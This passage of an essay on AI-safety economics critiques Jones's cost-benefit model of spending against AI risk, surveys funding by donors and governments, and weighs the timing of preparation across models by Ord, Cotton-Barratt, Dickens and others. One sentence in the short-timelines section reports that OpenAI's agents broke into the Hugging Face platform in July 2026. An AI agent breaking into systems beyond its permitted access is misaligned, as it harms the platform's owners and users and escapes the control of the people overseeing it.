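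He then finds the annual share of GDP at which a little more safety is worth exactly as much as the consumption people give up for it. In the baseline, where the danger comes after a period *T* of ten years, that share is 15.8 per cent in each of those years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent.

The time until the danger arrives affects how much to spend in three ways. If it is longer, spending can accumulate, so the same annual share removes more risk. The benefit also comes later, and Jones discounts future benefits at about 1 per cent a year. Finally, people have fewer years of life left to save. Jones's typical American is 40 years old with 40 years to live, so a life worth $10 million today is worth $7.5 million if the danger is ten years off and $5 million if it is twenty years off.

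With that last adjustment, the model justifies no spending at all if AGI is 40 years away, because the typical American has no years left to lose by then. But today's children would still be alive, as would people not yet born. When Jones also gives weight to one future generation as large as the present one, the baseline spending level rises from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. Much of the apparent case for spending less when AGI is distant therefore comes from leaving these people out.

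Spending nothing can also be the best choice. Jones's rough test is whether

effectiveness × *T* × willingness to pay < 1

Effectiveness is *e*, and willingness to pay is the value of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, willingness to pay is 0.6 of a year, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the threshold. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the starting risk were 0.1 per cent.

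The same test gives zero spending when the period is very short. With one year to go, willingness to pay rises to about 0.87 because the benefit is closer and people have more life ahead of them, but the product is only 0.5 × 1 × 0.87, or 0.43. Jones's explanation is that one year of spending is too little to reduce the risk much. He reports 16.9 per cent of GDP a year for a five-year period, 15.8 for ten and 10.2 for twenty. Solving his equation gives 4.4 per cent for a two-year period and a peak of about 17 per cent at six or seven years.

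### A gap in the accounting

These percentages are inconsistent with Jones's own value of a life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million a life is worth about $33,000. The spending also totals 1.58 years of GDP, more than twice the 0.6 of a year that Jones says removing all of the removable risk would be worth.

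The mismatch arises because Jones counts *T* years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when he calculates the cost. If the cost also runs for *T* years, *T* drops out of the test for spending nothing, leaving only effectiveness × willingness to pay. The baseline product falls from 3 to 0.3, or from 4.2 to 0.42 without the rounding in Jones's formula. The best budget at a 1 per cent risk is then zero, and spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent.

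Many AI researchers think the risk is higher than that. The median estimate in the survey by Grace and colleagues was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. The table shows the best annual spending as a share of GDP, calculated by Jones's method with the cost counted for every year.

| Length of period | Jones's method, 1% risk | Full cost, 1% risk | Full cost, 5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
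| 1 year | 0 | 0 | 34.9% |
| 2 years | 4.4% | 0 | 28.5% |
| 5 years | 16.9% | 0 | 16.9% |
| 10 years | 15.8% | 0 | 8.3% |
| 20 years | 10.2% | 0 | 1.5% |

When the full cost is included in the model, a nearer date never lowers the justified annual budget, even if very little time is left. At a 5 per cent risk, a nearer date raises the budget steeply.

There is still a good reason, but the model leaves it out. Jones treats a dollar spent in the last month of the period as equal to a dollar spent in the first. Real measures take time, and no amount of money helps a programme that would finish too late. Nobody could usefully spend a third of GDP on AI safety next year, because there are not enough trained people to hire. The large figures for one and two years are therefore estimates of what a remedy would be worth if one were available that quickly. The justified budget for a near date depends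 on how many such remedies exist, which is why Dora, in the earlier example, bought nothing although she was almost sure that AGI was close.

Jones also keeps the starting risk the same for every date. Someone who thinks early AGI is more dangerous because nobody would be ready for it should use a higher risk in the top rows of the table than in the bottom ones.

### Unknown risks and unknown remedies

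Jones's inputs are guesses, so he ran 10 million simulations with different values. He let the starting risk vary from 0 to 2 per cent, the removable share from 0 to 100 per cent, effectiveness from 0 to 99 per cent, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. On average, the best budget was 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65.1 per cent of the runs and zero in 33.1 per cent. When he let the starting risk go as high as 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP and the share of runs with a best budget of zero fell to 12.8 per cent.

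If the full cost were counted, optimal spending would be zero in a large majority of the main simulation's runs. The zeros would still follow the same pattern, which Jones traces to cases where the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. The simulations also leave out periods of less than five years, so they omit the one in four chance that Ruth, the invented forecaster, gives to AGI arriving within five years.

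Even in Jones's published results, the date affects the best budget less than the starting risk or the share of that risk that can be removed. Moving the danger from five years away to twenty lowers the best budget from 16.9 to 10.2 per cent of GDP. Raising the starting risk from 0.5 to 2 per cent increases the budget from 8.3 to 23.2 per cent, and raising the removable share from 20 to 80 per cent increases it from 5.9 to 20.8 per cent.

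Neither of those more influential inputs has a firm basis. In the slides *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lists doubts about the risk figure, including overconfidence, the framing of survey questions and the sympathies of the people who ran the survey. One critic quoted in the slides, former AAAI president Thomas Dietterich, complained that the survey's questions focus on how much to worry rather than on careful analysis of the risks. Jones's baseline of 1 per cent is already well below the survey's medians, which weakens this criticism somewhat, but his answer still changes roughly in proportion to a number that nobody can measure. However, Lashkari raises the possibility that people who distrust any single estimate might reasonably plan for the worst credible one, and so spend more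 than the average estimate implies.

There is even less evidence on how well such spending works. Jones ended a July 2025 presentation by asking what evidence exists. His baseline value of one half is an assumption, and a pessimistic one compared with some proposals. Felix's hypothetical research programme, described earlier, removed 1 per cent of the risk for $10 billion. On Jones's baseline, $10 billion spent in the United States would remove about a hundredth of 1 per cent, roughly ninety times less.

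A lack of money may not be the obstacle. Gans, in *I think we will be ok*, argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI's improvement dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable economically. Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, so spending on safety is hard to separate from the choice of how fast to go. This objection is strong for loss of control, where nobody has a proven technical method, but weaker for misuse, since a government can buy tests and better defences against cyberattacks today. If slowing down is the main remedy, the Covid comparison fits better than its critics allow, because society would again be giving up output.

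The value of a life is also open to question. Chevalier examined US spending on protection from asteroids, which could also kill everybody. She estimates that about $3 billion spent on tracking and deflection reduced by 12 in a million the chance of a collision that would wipe out the American population over ten years. With 340 million people at risk, that is about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the value Jones uses for the same horizon. Using her figure in Jones's test for spending nothing lowers the product from 3 to 0.3.

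This could mean that people care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths. Chevalier also suggests that the public struggles to judge very small probabilities, and that each country leaves others to pay. Those two reasons would explain why governments spend too little, but they would not justify the lower figure. In a 2023 survey she cites, only 9 per cent of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence.

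Spending that passes a cost-benefit test may still not be the best use of money. A reader commenting on Impatient_Longtermist's *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), a forum post about Jones's paper, points out that some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, about one two-thousandth of the value Jones places on a life. Impatient_Longtermist replies that Jones is following the method governments use for their own citizens. That describes the paper fairly, but a donor who can give anywhere still has to compare AI safety with those charities.

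### When the harm comes long after AGI

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get far larger numbers by asking a different question. They imagine a benevolent planner who can make an AI catastrophe impossible by giving up a fixed share of the world's consumption every year, for ever. In one set of calculations, they assume that AI makes the economy grow by 30 per cent a year, that the planner discounts the future at 3 per cent, and that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The last assumption gives a lower bound, because Growiec and Prettner think people are more averse to risk than it implies. Even so, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption to avoid a 10 per cent chance of extinction at the moment AI takes control, and 92 per cent to avoid certain extinction a century after that moment.

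The discount rate hardly matters for the immediate danger. Raising it from 1 to 5 per cent lowers the share from about 98 to 81 per cent. For extinction a century later, the same increase lowers the share from almost everything to 27 per cent. Two people who agree that a danger is a hundred years off can therefore reach opposite conclusions about a budget only because one of them is more patient.

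These figures measure something different from Jones's 15.8 per cent. They assume the payment buys complete safety, and the model has no term for how effective the spending is, so they resemble the ceilings in the first table. The prospect of 30 per cent growth also raises them, because it gives the planner a much richer future to protect. Growiec and Prettner count time from when AI takes control, so their century is the delay between the takeover and the harm. Their tables therefore give the same result whether AGI is expected in 2030 or 2080.

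They also find that, in their baseline, the planner would refuse to develop such AI at all if the chance of immediate extinction were above 0.28 per cent. In that baseline, each doubling of consumption adds less wellbeing than the one before.

### What governments, donors and companies spend

Growiec and Prettner call present underinvestment "colossal", but they cite a spending figure of $50 million for 2020, and spending has grown a lot since then. Impatient_Longtermist puts the global total for 2024 at just over $100 million, without saying what it includes. The forum post *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects earlier estimates of about $9 million for 2017 and $40 million for 2019, though the 2019 figure covers only money from the effective altruism movement.

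The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives more recent figures for private donors. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 amount. A running total on its website rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of 2026, which at that pace would come to about $350 million for the year. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million, according to one of its job advertisements, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20 million to $40 million. These add up to roughly half a billion dollars for 2026, though much of that is planned or extrapolated.

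That sum leaves out Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Stan writes that the next wave of AI safety funding depends on AI companies' stock-market listings. If so, donors will have the most to give when investors are most optimistic about AI, which is also when AGI is likely to seem near.

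Adding up the amounts recipients report would count some of this money twice. For example, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments that the research organisation received in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others.

Governments now appear to spend more on AI safety than donors do. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces the field's grants and publications, dates this change to around 2023 and attributes it to half a dozen public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union. It counts the roughly $268 million invested in safety start-ups separately, because investors expect a return. Individual government grants can be small. Canada's contribution to a British-led programme of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, supports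 four projects with up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

Company figures need the most care. OpenAI announced $1 billion for cyberdefence in September 2026, but according to The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026), this consists of subsidised access to OpenAI's own security tools. The amount therefore depends partly on the prices OpenAI sets. The OpenAI Foundation, the company's charitable arm, says it has distributed $855 million since March 2026, as Al Bayan reports in *300 مليار دولار.. لماذا يتجه عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى الأعمال الخيرية؟*. That total covers all the foundation's causes, including medical research. The laboratories' spending on making their own models safe is harder to establish, because the salaries and computing time are part of general research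 budgets.

Even a generous estimate of total spending, $5 billion a year, is less than 0.02 per cent of American GDP. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and that 1 per cent of GDP would be more than $310 billion (Gilson 2026). In slides from August 2025, he called $100 billion a year straightforward to justify. That is twenty times the $5 billion estimate.

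Correcting the accounting removes Jones's support for those sums at a 1 per cent risk, but does not show that the present few billion is enough. A society spending so little may still have cheap and effective measures left to buy, and a formula based on spending whole years of GDP would miss them. A 1 per cent risk to 340 million Americans, at $10 million each, is an expected loss of $34 trillion. An extra $10 billion would pay for itself if it removed 0.03 per cent of that risk. Jones's baseline implies about a third of that reduction, and Felix's programme would achieve more than thirty times as much.

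## Whether preparation for a distant AGI can wait

People who agree that AI risk justifies a large budget can still disagree about when to spend it. Jones's totals do not show which timing is best, because his model assumes that a dollar spent in the final month does as much good as one spent in the first. Someone who expects AGI in the 2040s might prefer to invest the money now and pay for research in the 2030s, when the danger should be easier to see.

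### The argument for waiting

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of this view in an interview in early 2015. The forum post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means unfriendly AI) quotes him comparing work against evil AI with work against overpopulation on Mars. Mars might have that problem in hundreds of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he repeated the comparison at a San Francisco conference a year later. He said in another interview, Stanford News' *Stanford’s Robot Makers*, that general intelligence might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

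Ng did not spell out every step. A complete argument for waiting needs four premises:

1. AGI is probably far off.
2. Preparing for it takes less time than remains.
3. Work done later will be better informed.
4. Waiting loses nothing that people cannot get back.

If all four are true, the money should stay invested for now.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell answers Ng that the right time to start worrying about a problem depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he argues, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work.

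Each comparison relies on an assumption that favors its conclusion. Mars could become overpopulated only after a long, visible period of settlement, so people in Ng's example would have plenty of warning. In Russell's example, people know when the asteroid will arrive and how it would do harm, so early work is unlikely to address the wrong problem. AGI has no agreed arrival date, and people who prepare early may prepare for the wrong kind of system.

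### Dates and lead times

If AGI is centuries away, Ng is right that preparation can wait, even if it would take fifty years. None of the large surveys gives a date that late. AGI could still arrive early, even though most of the surveys' dates are far enough off to make waiting look reasonable.

Suppose an official is planning a research programme that needs ten years. Her median date for AGI is 24 years away, and she sees a one in five chance that it will arrive within 13 years, which is close to what the LEAP experts said in 2026. To have an 80 per cent chance of finishing before AGI arrives, she has to start within three years. If she waits 14 years, the programme will finish at her median date, so she has only an even chance of finishing in time.

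| Marta starts | Programme is ready | Chance that AGI comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 10 | 11% |
| In 3 years | Year 13 | 20% |
| In 5 years | Year 15 | 26% |
| In 10 years | Year 20 | 40% |
| In 14 years | Year 24 | 50% |

The figures for the other years come from fitting a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of late dates, to her two estimates. Even if she starts today, she has an 11 per cent chance of being too late, and only quicker measures can help in that case.

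Whether Marta could wait and then make up the time by hiring more people depends on what the philosopher Toby Ord calls serial depth, the number of stages that must follow one another. Builders cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If Marta's programme has five stages of two years each, and doubling the staff shortens every stage by a quarter, the programme still takes seven and a half years. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) was less sure about serial depth than about anything else in his analysis. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. Research that opens a new field may need longer, and so may treaties, because states have to negotiate them before anyone can build the means of checking compliance.

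### Whether later work is better informed

Ord's main argument for waiting is that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help against it. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later learn that AI was not the greatest risk, that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Later researchers will also have better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

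Marta can work out how much better the later work would have to be to justify waiting. Suppose her programme costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion if it is ready in time. Starting now gives it an 88.5 per cent chance of being ready in time, so the net benefit is $78.5 billion. If she waits three years, the chance drops to 80 per cent. At a 5 per cent return she needs to set aside only $8.6 billion today, but the net benefit still falls to $71.4 billion. Waiting three years is worthwhile only if the extra knowledge makes the programme at least 9 per cent more effective. For a ten-year wait, the programme would have to be about 40 per cent more effective.

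Those thresholds are easy to meet if Ord is even roughly right. A tenfold improvement would justify waiting even if there were only a 50% chance of finishing in time. The history of the field gives him some support. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, so a researcher who tried to secure particular AI systems in 2014 was working on rather different ones. There is therefore a serious case for waiting to do specialised technical research.

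Companies will reveal what advanced systems look like by building them, but finding out which safety methods work requires safety research. Ord accepts that some early research is worth doing for this reason, and because it gives the subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers. A commenter on his essay added that a movement with no real research to show attracts people who like to talk about doing research.

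Ord thought three kinds of work were worth more the earlier they were done, and he never concluded that people should hold on to their money. Course setting means finding out whether the effort is heading the wrong way, which is easier to correct before the effort gets large. Self-improvement means gaining skills, influence or better organisation, which bring benefits for longer if gained early. Growth means working now to bring in more labour later, and Ord suggested that one early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred later hours. He warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse. The median expert forecasts for AGI were then 2040 to 2050, and he advised spending the next decade mainly on these three kinds of work and leaving most of the research on specific risks for the decades after that.

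### What waiting can lose

Growth in the number of researchers is also the clearest example of a permanent loss from waiting. If each trained researcher trains another every five years, a group of ten becomes 160 in 20 years. If the group waits ten years to begin, it reaches only 40 by the same date, and money cannot quickly buy the missing 120. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord recalls that about ten years earlier Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance", a term Ord did not then understand. Hundreds of people now work in the field, and governments compete for them.

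Some opportunities also depend on who holds power. Ord points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, different companies may lead the industry, the United States will have a different president, and China may have built a chip industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. Safeguards that rely on a few American companies or on control of the chip supply may be impossible by then. Delay could make other safeguards easier, since high unemployment caused by AI might make voters willing to accept far stricter rules.

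Acting early can also do harm that is hard to undo. If campaigners name a year and it passes uneventfully, the public may stop listening. Ord expects some of this in 2027 because so many people have heard of the scenario *AI 2027*. The lost credibility could hold back preparation for the later dates that respondents in most surveys consider more likely. This is a reason to be careful about predictions, but a much weaker reason to put off training researchers or setting up a testing body, since neither requires anyone to commit to a date.

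### Why an unlikely early arrival can deserve more work

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) shows why it may be wrong to aim most work at late arrival, even if AGI is much more likely to come late. One more researcher today adds little if AGI comes late, because many people will have worked on safety by then, but adds more if it comes soon, because today's researchers are nearly all there will ever be.

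Cotton-Barratt compares arrival within 20 years ("soon", or S) with arrival 20 to 70 years away ("later", or L). Nobody knows how hard either version of the safety problem is, so he assumes that each doubling of the total work adds the same amount to the chance of solving it. Going from ten researchers to 20 then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, and an extra researcher is worth ten times as much in the smaller group. The value of extra work on the early problem, relative to the later one, is

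[*p*(S) / *p*(L)] × [*n*(S) / *n*(L)] × [*r*(L) / *r*(S)]

where *p* is the probability of facing the problem, *n* is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and *r* is the total work that the problem will receive before a solution is due.

He collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that work on the early problem was 1.5 times as relevant as work on the later one, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the early problem was worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, even though early arrival was much less likely.

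For example, a team might give early arrival a 20 per cent chance and later arrival 80 per cent, when nobody has yet worked on either problem. If no one else ever joins in, then under Cotton-Barratt's assumption the team should put 20 per cent of its effort into the early problem. If later researchers will add three times the team's total effort to the later problem, the best share for the early problem rises to 80 per cent, and if they will add four times the team's total effort, it rises to 100 per cent.

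All this assumes that later researchers will work on the problem whatever anyone does today. Cotton-Barratt's second model instead assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1 per cent boost now remains a 1 per cent boost for ever. The value of extra work on the later problem is then reduced only by the work already done on it, not by the total it will eventually receive. His colleagues' median estimate was that the later problem had already received three times as much work as the earlier one. This gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one.

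Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them. The inputs are weak. Each rests on only five to eight estimates, which varied so much that the first model gives 0.12 with all the lowest estimates and 153 with all the highest. The models support only the modest conclusion that neither kind of work is better than the other by several orders of magnitude. That is still enough to show that "prepare later" does not simply follow from "AGI will probably come late".

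He also suspected that people would neglect early arrival for a less respectable reason, which is that few want to spend 20 years on something that will most likely look like a waste of time afterwards. AI Digest's forecasters now put their median date for AI that beats humans at every cognitive task at 2030, five years before his "soon" period ends.

### How fast to spend a fixed fund

A donor with a fixed amount of capital must decide what share to spend each year. Money left in the market grows, but it can no longer pay for preparation once AGI arrives. Suppose a $100 million fund earns 5 per cent a year and becomes worthless when AGI arrives. If the chance of arrival in the coming year is 2 per cent, waiting a year leaves an expected $102.9 million for safety work, so the fund should wait. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected amount falls to $94.5 million, so the fund should spend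 now. Spending now and waiting are equally good when the chance is about 4.8 per cent.

On Marta's curve, the chance in any one year never gets that high, so she would save forever under this rule. The rule is too simple because it treats the hundredth project in a year as being as valuable as the first. In practice a fund that tries to spend everything at once runs out of good projects, which is a reason to start earlier and spread the money over many years.

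Michael Dickens, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, built a model that weighs these considerations. In the model, all donors act together and decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing when AGI will come or how much research will make it safe. If AGI arrives before they have funded enough research, everyone dies. Otherwise, humanity survives and the donors spend whatever money is left on other good things.

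*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) also models a single fund, which buys both research and influence over the people who develop AI. Together these determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so the first steps of preparation add little, the middle ones add a lot, and later ones add less and less.

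| Median date of AGI | Best yearly spending in Dickens's model | Best yearly spending in Cook and Corlouer's model, 2022–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 years away | 5% of capital in the first decade, then 1–2% | 25–35% |
| 18 years away | Not reported | 6–18% |
| About 30 years away | Up to 3%, near the median date | 5–15% |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% | Not reported |

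In both models, an earlier AGI date means faster spending. But Cook and Corlouer's rates are two to seven times as high as the other model's, and only theirs imply that donors were clearly spending too slowly. Cook and Corlouer estimate that donors were spending at most 3 per cent a year. Of the $4 billion they assume donors had committed to AI risk, 3 per cent is $120 million a year and 35 per cent is $1.4 billion.

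The largest source of the disagreement is probably how each analysis values money left unspent when AGI arrives. Dickens gives it value if the AGI is safe, while Cook and Corlouer count only the chance that AGI goes well. In the simple example above, letting the fund keep half its value after AGI raises the break-even chance of arrival from 4.8 to 9.5 per cent a year, so saving makes sense in many more cases. When an earlier draft of Dickens's work gave leftover money no value, the best plan was to spend much more each decade, and under some conditions everything at once. Nobody knows which assumption is right, and Dickens notes that AGI might make charitable capital useless. Cook and Corlouer's assumption better suits a fund that may pay only for AI safety, because such a fund has no use for leftover money.

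Their model also includes reasons for spending sooner that Dickens leaves out. Influence gets more expensive as others compete for it, and in most of their scenarios it takes about half the budget. They also assume that donors' capital was growing by 20 per cent a year, slowing to 8.5 per cent over a decade. When they assume slower growth, the best spending rate falls, probably because a fast-growing fund will later have far more money than good projects and so loses little by spending now. Donors can also lose capital they plan to spend later for reasons unrelated to AGI. One of the two donors they named was the FTX Foundation, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt within a month of their publication.

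The difficulty of making AGI safe also affects how quickly to spend, but the direction of the effect depends on the timeline. With a median arrival date of 2030, Cook and Corlouer's fund should spend about 25 per cent a year if the problem is easy and 35 per cent if it is hard. With a median of 2040, it should spend 18 per cent if the problem is easy and only 6 to 8 per cent if it is hard. If there is time, a fund that is far from the steep part of the curve does better to save until it can afford to reach it. Saving was also best when Cook and Corlouer gave the fund a tenth of its starting money.

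A donor who expects AGI late gains much less from choosing the best spending schedule than one who expects it soon. If AGI's median date is 2030 and the problem is of medium difficulty, the best schedule improves the chance of success by 39 per cent compared with spending a steady 4 per cent a year. If the median date is 2050, the gain is 12 per cent, or under 2 per cent if the problem is hard. These figures do not measure how much a fund would lose if it spent fast and AGI came late.

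Cook and Corlouer also tested a "fire alarm", a moment shortly before AGI when the fund learns the date and can spend what remains. A six-month warning, in which the fund spends 10 per cent of its money, improves the result by 36 per cent. A year's warning, in which it spends 20 per cent, improves it by 56 per cent. The prospect of an alarm makes it best to spend faster beforehand rather than hold more money back.

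Both models rest on guessed inputs and overstate how smoothly money turns into useful work. When a reader asked about people instead of money, Dickens made a version in which workers either do research or recruit and train others. He assumed that the field had 1 per cent of the workers it would need, that recruiting expanded it by 20 per cent a year, and that AGI's median arrival date was 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan was for everyone to recruit until 2050. This takes Ord's case for growth to its limit, because nobody would do research until there was a 50 per cent chance that AGI had already arrived.

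### When only a year or two may remain

A very near date rules out most of this. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, and several forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) estimated a median date of perhaps early 2028 for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, unless somebody slowed development. On that view, avoiding catastrophe may well require a pause or strict limits on the pace of development within six to 12 months, and most non-technical people in AI safety were working on things that would produce results too late.

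Jurkovic instead recommends three kinds of campaign. The first would persuade AI companies to slow down or pause without waiting for governments. The second would seek a law or an executive order in California. The third would lobby Congress or the president, but only if there is an incident about ten times as severe as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Jurkovic also recommends that technical researchers outside the companies measure AI progress, track how companies use their computing power, and investigate signs of dangerous behaviour, to provide a basis for a pause. Jurkovic still wants some people to work on making AI systems safe, in case nobody slows down.

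Nothing on this list resembles Marta's ten-year programme or Ord's patient effort to build a movement. The items on it don't necessarily cost more, since a campaign to change one company's policy may be far cheaper than a decade of research.

The weakness of such a plan is that it depends heavily on the forecast. In *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (December 2024), Jurkovic expected AGI in about three years. By February 2026, Jurkovic's median forecast had moved to the end of 2029 because AI had affected the world less in 2025 than Jurkovic had predicted. By November it was close again. Anyone who changed their career plans after each revision would have done so twice in 2026.

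Even within 18 months, preparation can come early or late. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory whose AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts in that time. At the start, the laboratory uses half of its computing power to make AI more capable, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers. A regulator may move some of the customers' share to safety, as long as customers lose no more than about two months' worth of service.

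In Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion, so early knowledge protects for longer. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of the AI's development, and one discovery would halve the remaining danger. Making the discovery at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe to 50 per cent, while making it at the halfway point lowers the chance only to 58 per cent. Customers also lose less when the laboratory takes computing power from them early, because the models they use are still weak.

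Gan calculates that extra safety research, done mostly early, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent with a lower starting risk. The reduction comes from both doing more research and doing it sooner. Gan takes the 75 per cent figure from the AI Futures Project as an assumption, not an estimate.

The case for going early also rests on Gan's assumption that progress in safety research depends on its share of computing power, not the amount. Total computing power doubles every six months, so 5 per cent of it at the end of the period is eight times as much as 5 per cent at the start. If eight times the computing power produced eight times the knowledge, the laboratory would have a good reason to wait. Gan accepts that the case for going early can fail if safety research becomes much more productive during the period, as it might if AI systems learn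 to do it well.

### Covering early and late arrival together

If AGI doesn't arrive until 2040, a year of campaigning in 2027 will have trained few researchers and founded few institutions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that a plan is bad if it assumes the crucial events will come in 2027 and has no fallback, and also if it needs them to come later. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

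Ord expects transformative AI later but reaches a similar position. In *Broad Timelines*, he gives 2038 as his median, with an 80 per cent range of three to a hundred years. He argues that uncertainty does not justify delay. He says a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year cannot carry on as if it won't, and that the uncertainty about AI will probably last until only crude responses are possible. But he thinks people already working on AI risk may have gone beyond insuring against early arrival and begun to bet on it.

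Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years from first plan to real influence. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. If his next best project is worth only half as much, he should still write the book. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have its effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives first. For someone with Jurkovic's dates, the book would keep very little of its value.

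Cook and Corlouer's model gives less support to planning for a late date. If the median forecast is near, saving money for the case where AGI comes late is only occasionally the best plan. Among other things, success must be unlikely soon but much more likely after a few decades of preparation, and there must be few other dangers in the meantime. Some work done in a hurry will also be useful if AGI comes late, such as a good way of measuring AI progress, which will still be useful in 2040. If AGI comes in 2028, a half-finished doctorate does nothing for safety. This is a reason to lean towards preparing for early arrival, but not to abandon slow projects altogether.

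How much to favour preparing for an early AGI over a late one depends on what other people are doing. On 30 November 2026, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published Rodriguez's *It's still up to us in 2027*, which urges listeners who expect superintelligence within a year or two to leave their present work for AI safety. If one person does so, the world is only slightly less prepared for a late arrival. But Cotton-Barratt's case for concentrating on the early problem assumed that many more people would work on the later one. Somebody has to recruit and train those people, and nobody will have done so by 2040 if every funder and teacher switches to projects that finish within a year.

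## Whether a nearer date makes people want more preparation

A planner who works through dates, costs and lead times has good reason to let the expected date of AGI affect what she buys and when she starts, but most people form opinions about AI without such calculations. Researchers can test whether a nearer date makes people want more preparation by giving different dates to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers, but hardly any have done so. In the best such experiment, which used 2026, 2030 and 2060, the date made almost no difference to the policies people supported.

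### How distance is supposed to work

Psychological distance is how remote an event feels. Levit, Grinfeld and colleagues distinguish four kinds in *Level of Detail in Near and Far Future Imagined Events*: distance in time, in space, in social relationship (it happens to strangers) and in probability (it may never happen). The distinction is part of construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events abstractly and about near ones in concrete detail. For example, someone might think of a house move in ten years as a fresh start, but think of a move next Tuesday in terms of packing boxes and hiring a van.

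If a nearer date makes AGI easier to picture, people will probably worry about it more, and that worry will probably make them want more done about it. Sentience Institute, a research group that surveys Americans about AI, drew this conclusion from its own results, advising policymakers to expect more public support for AI laws because many respondents expected AGI within five years.

Construal level theory doesn't clearly support that last step. In experiments published in 1998, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope found that people judge a distant plan mainly by how desirable its result is, and a near one more by how feasible it is. A voter who likes the idea of controlling AI some day may therefore start thinking about taxes and paperwork once the day is close. A prediction that AGI will arrive in two years may also make it seem less likely than before to a reader who finds the date absurd.

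Research on climate change has run into both problems. Experiments on distance have had mixed effects on climate attitudes, partly because most did not vary the four kinds of distance separately, according to the working paper *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans’ Climate Change Preferences* (2025). A flood next year in the reader's own town is near in time, space and social relationship, so a strong reaction to it cannot show which kind of nearness mattered. The working paper's experiment showed 700 Republicans a series of disasters and varied each kind of distance independently. The findings the paper presents first concern how severe a disaster is and how socially close its victims are.

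### An experiment with three dates

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each of these groups read a different date for this "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060), while the control group read no date.

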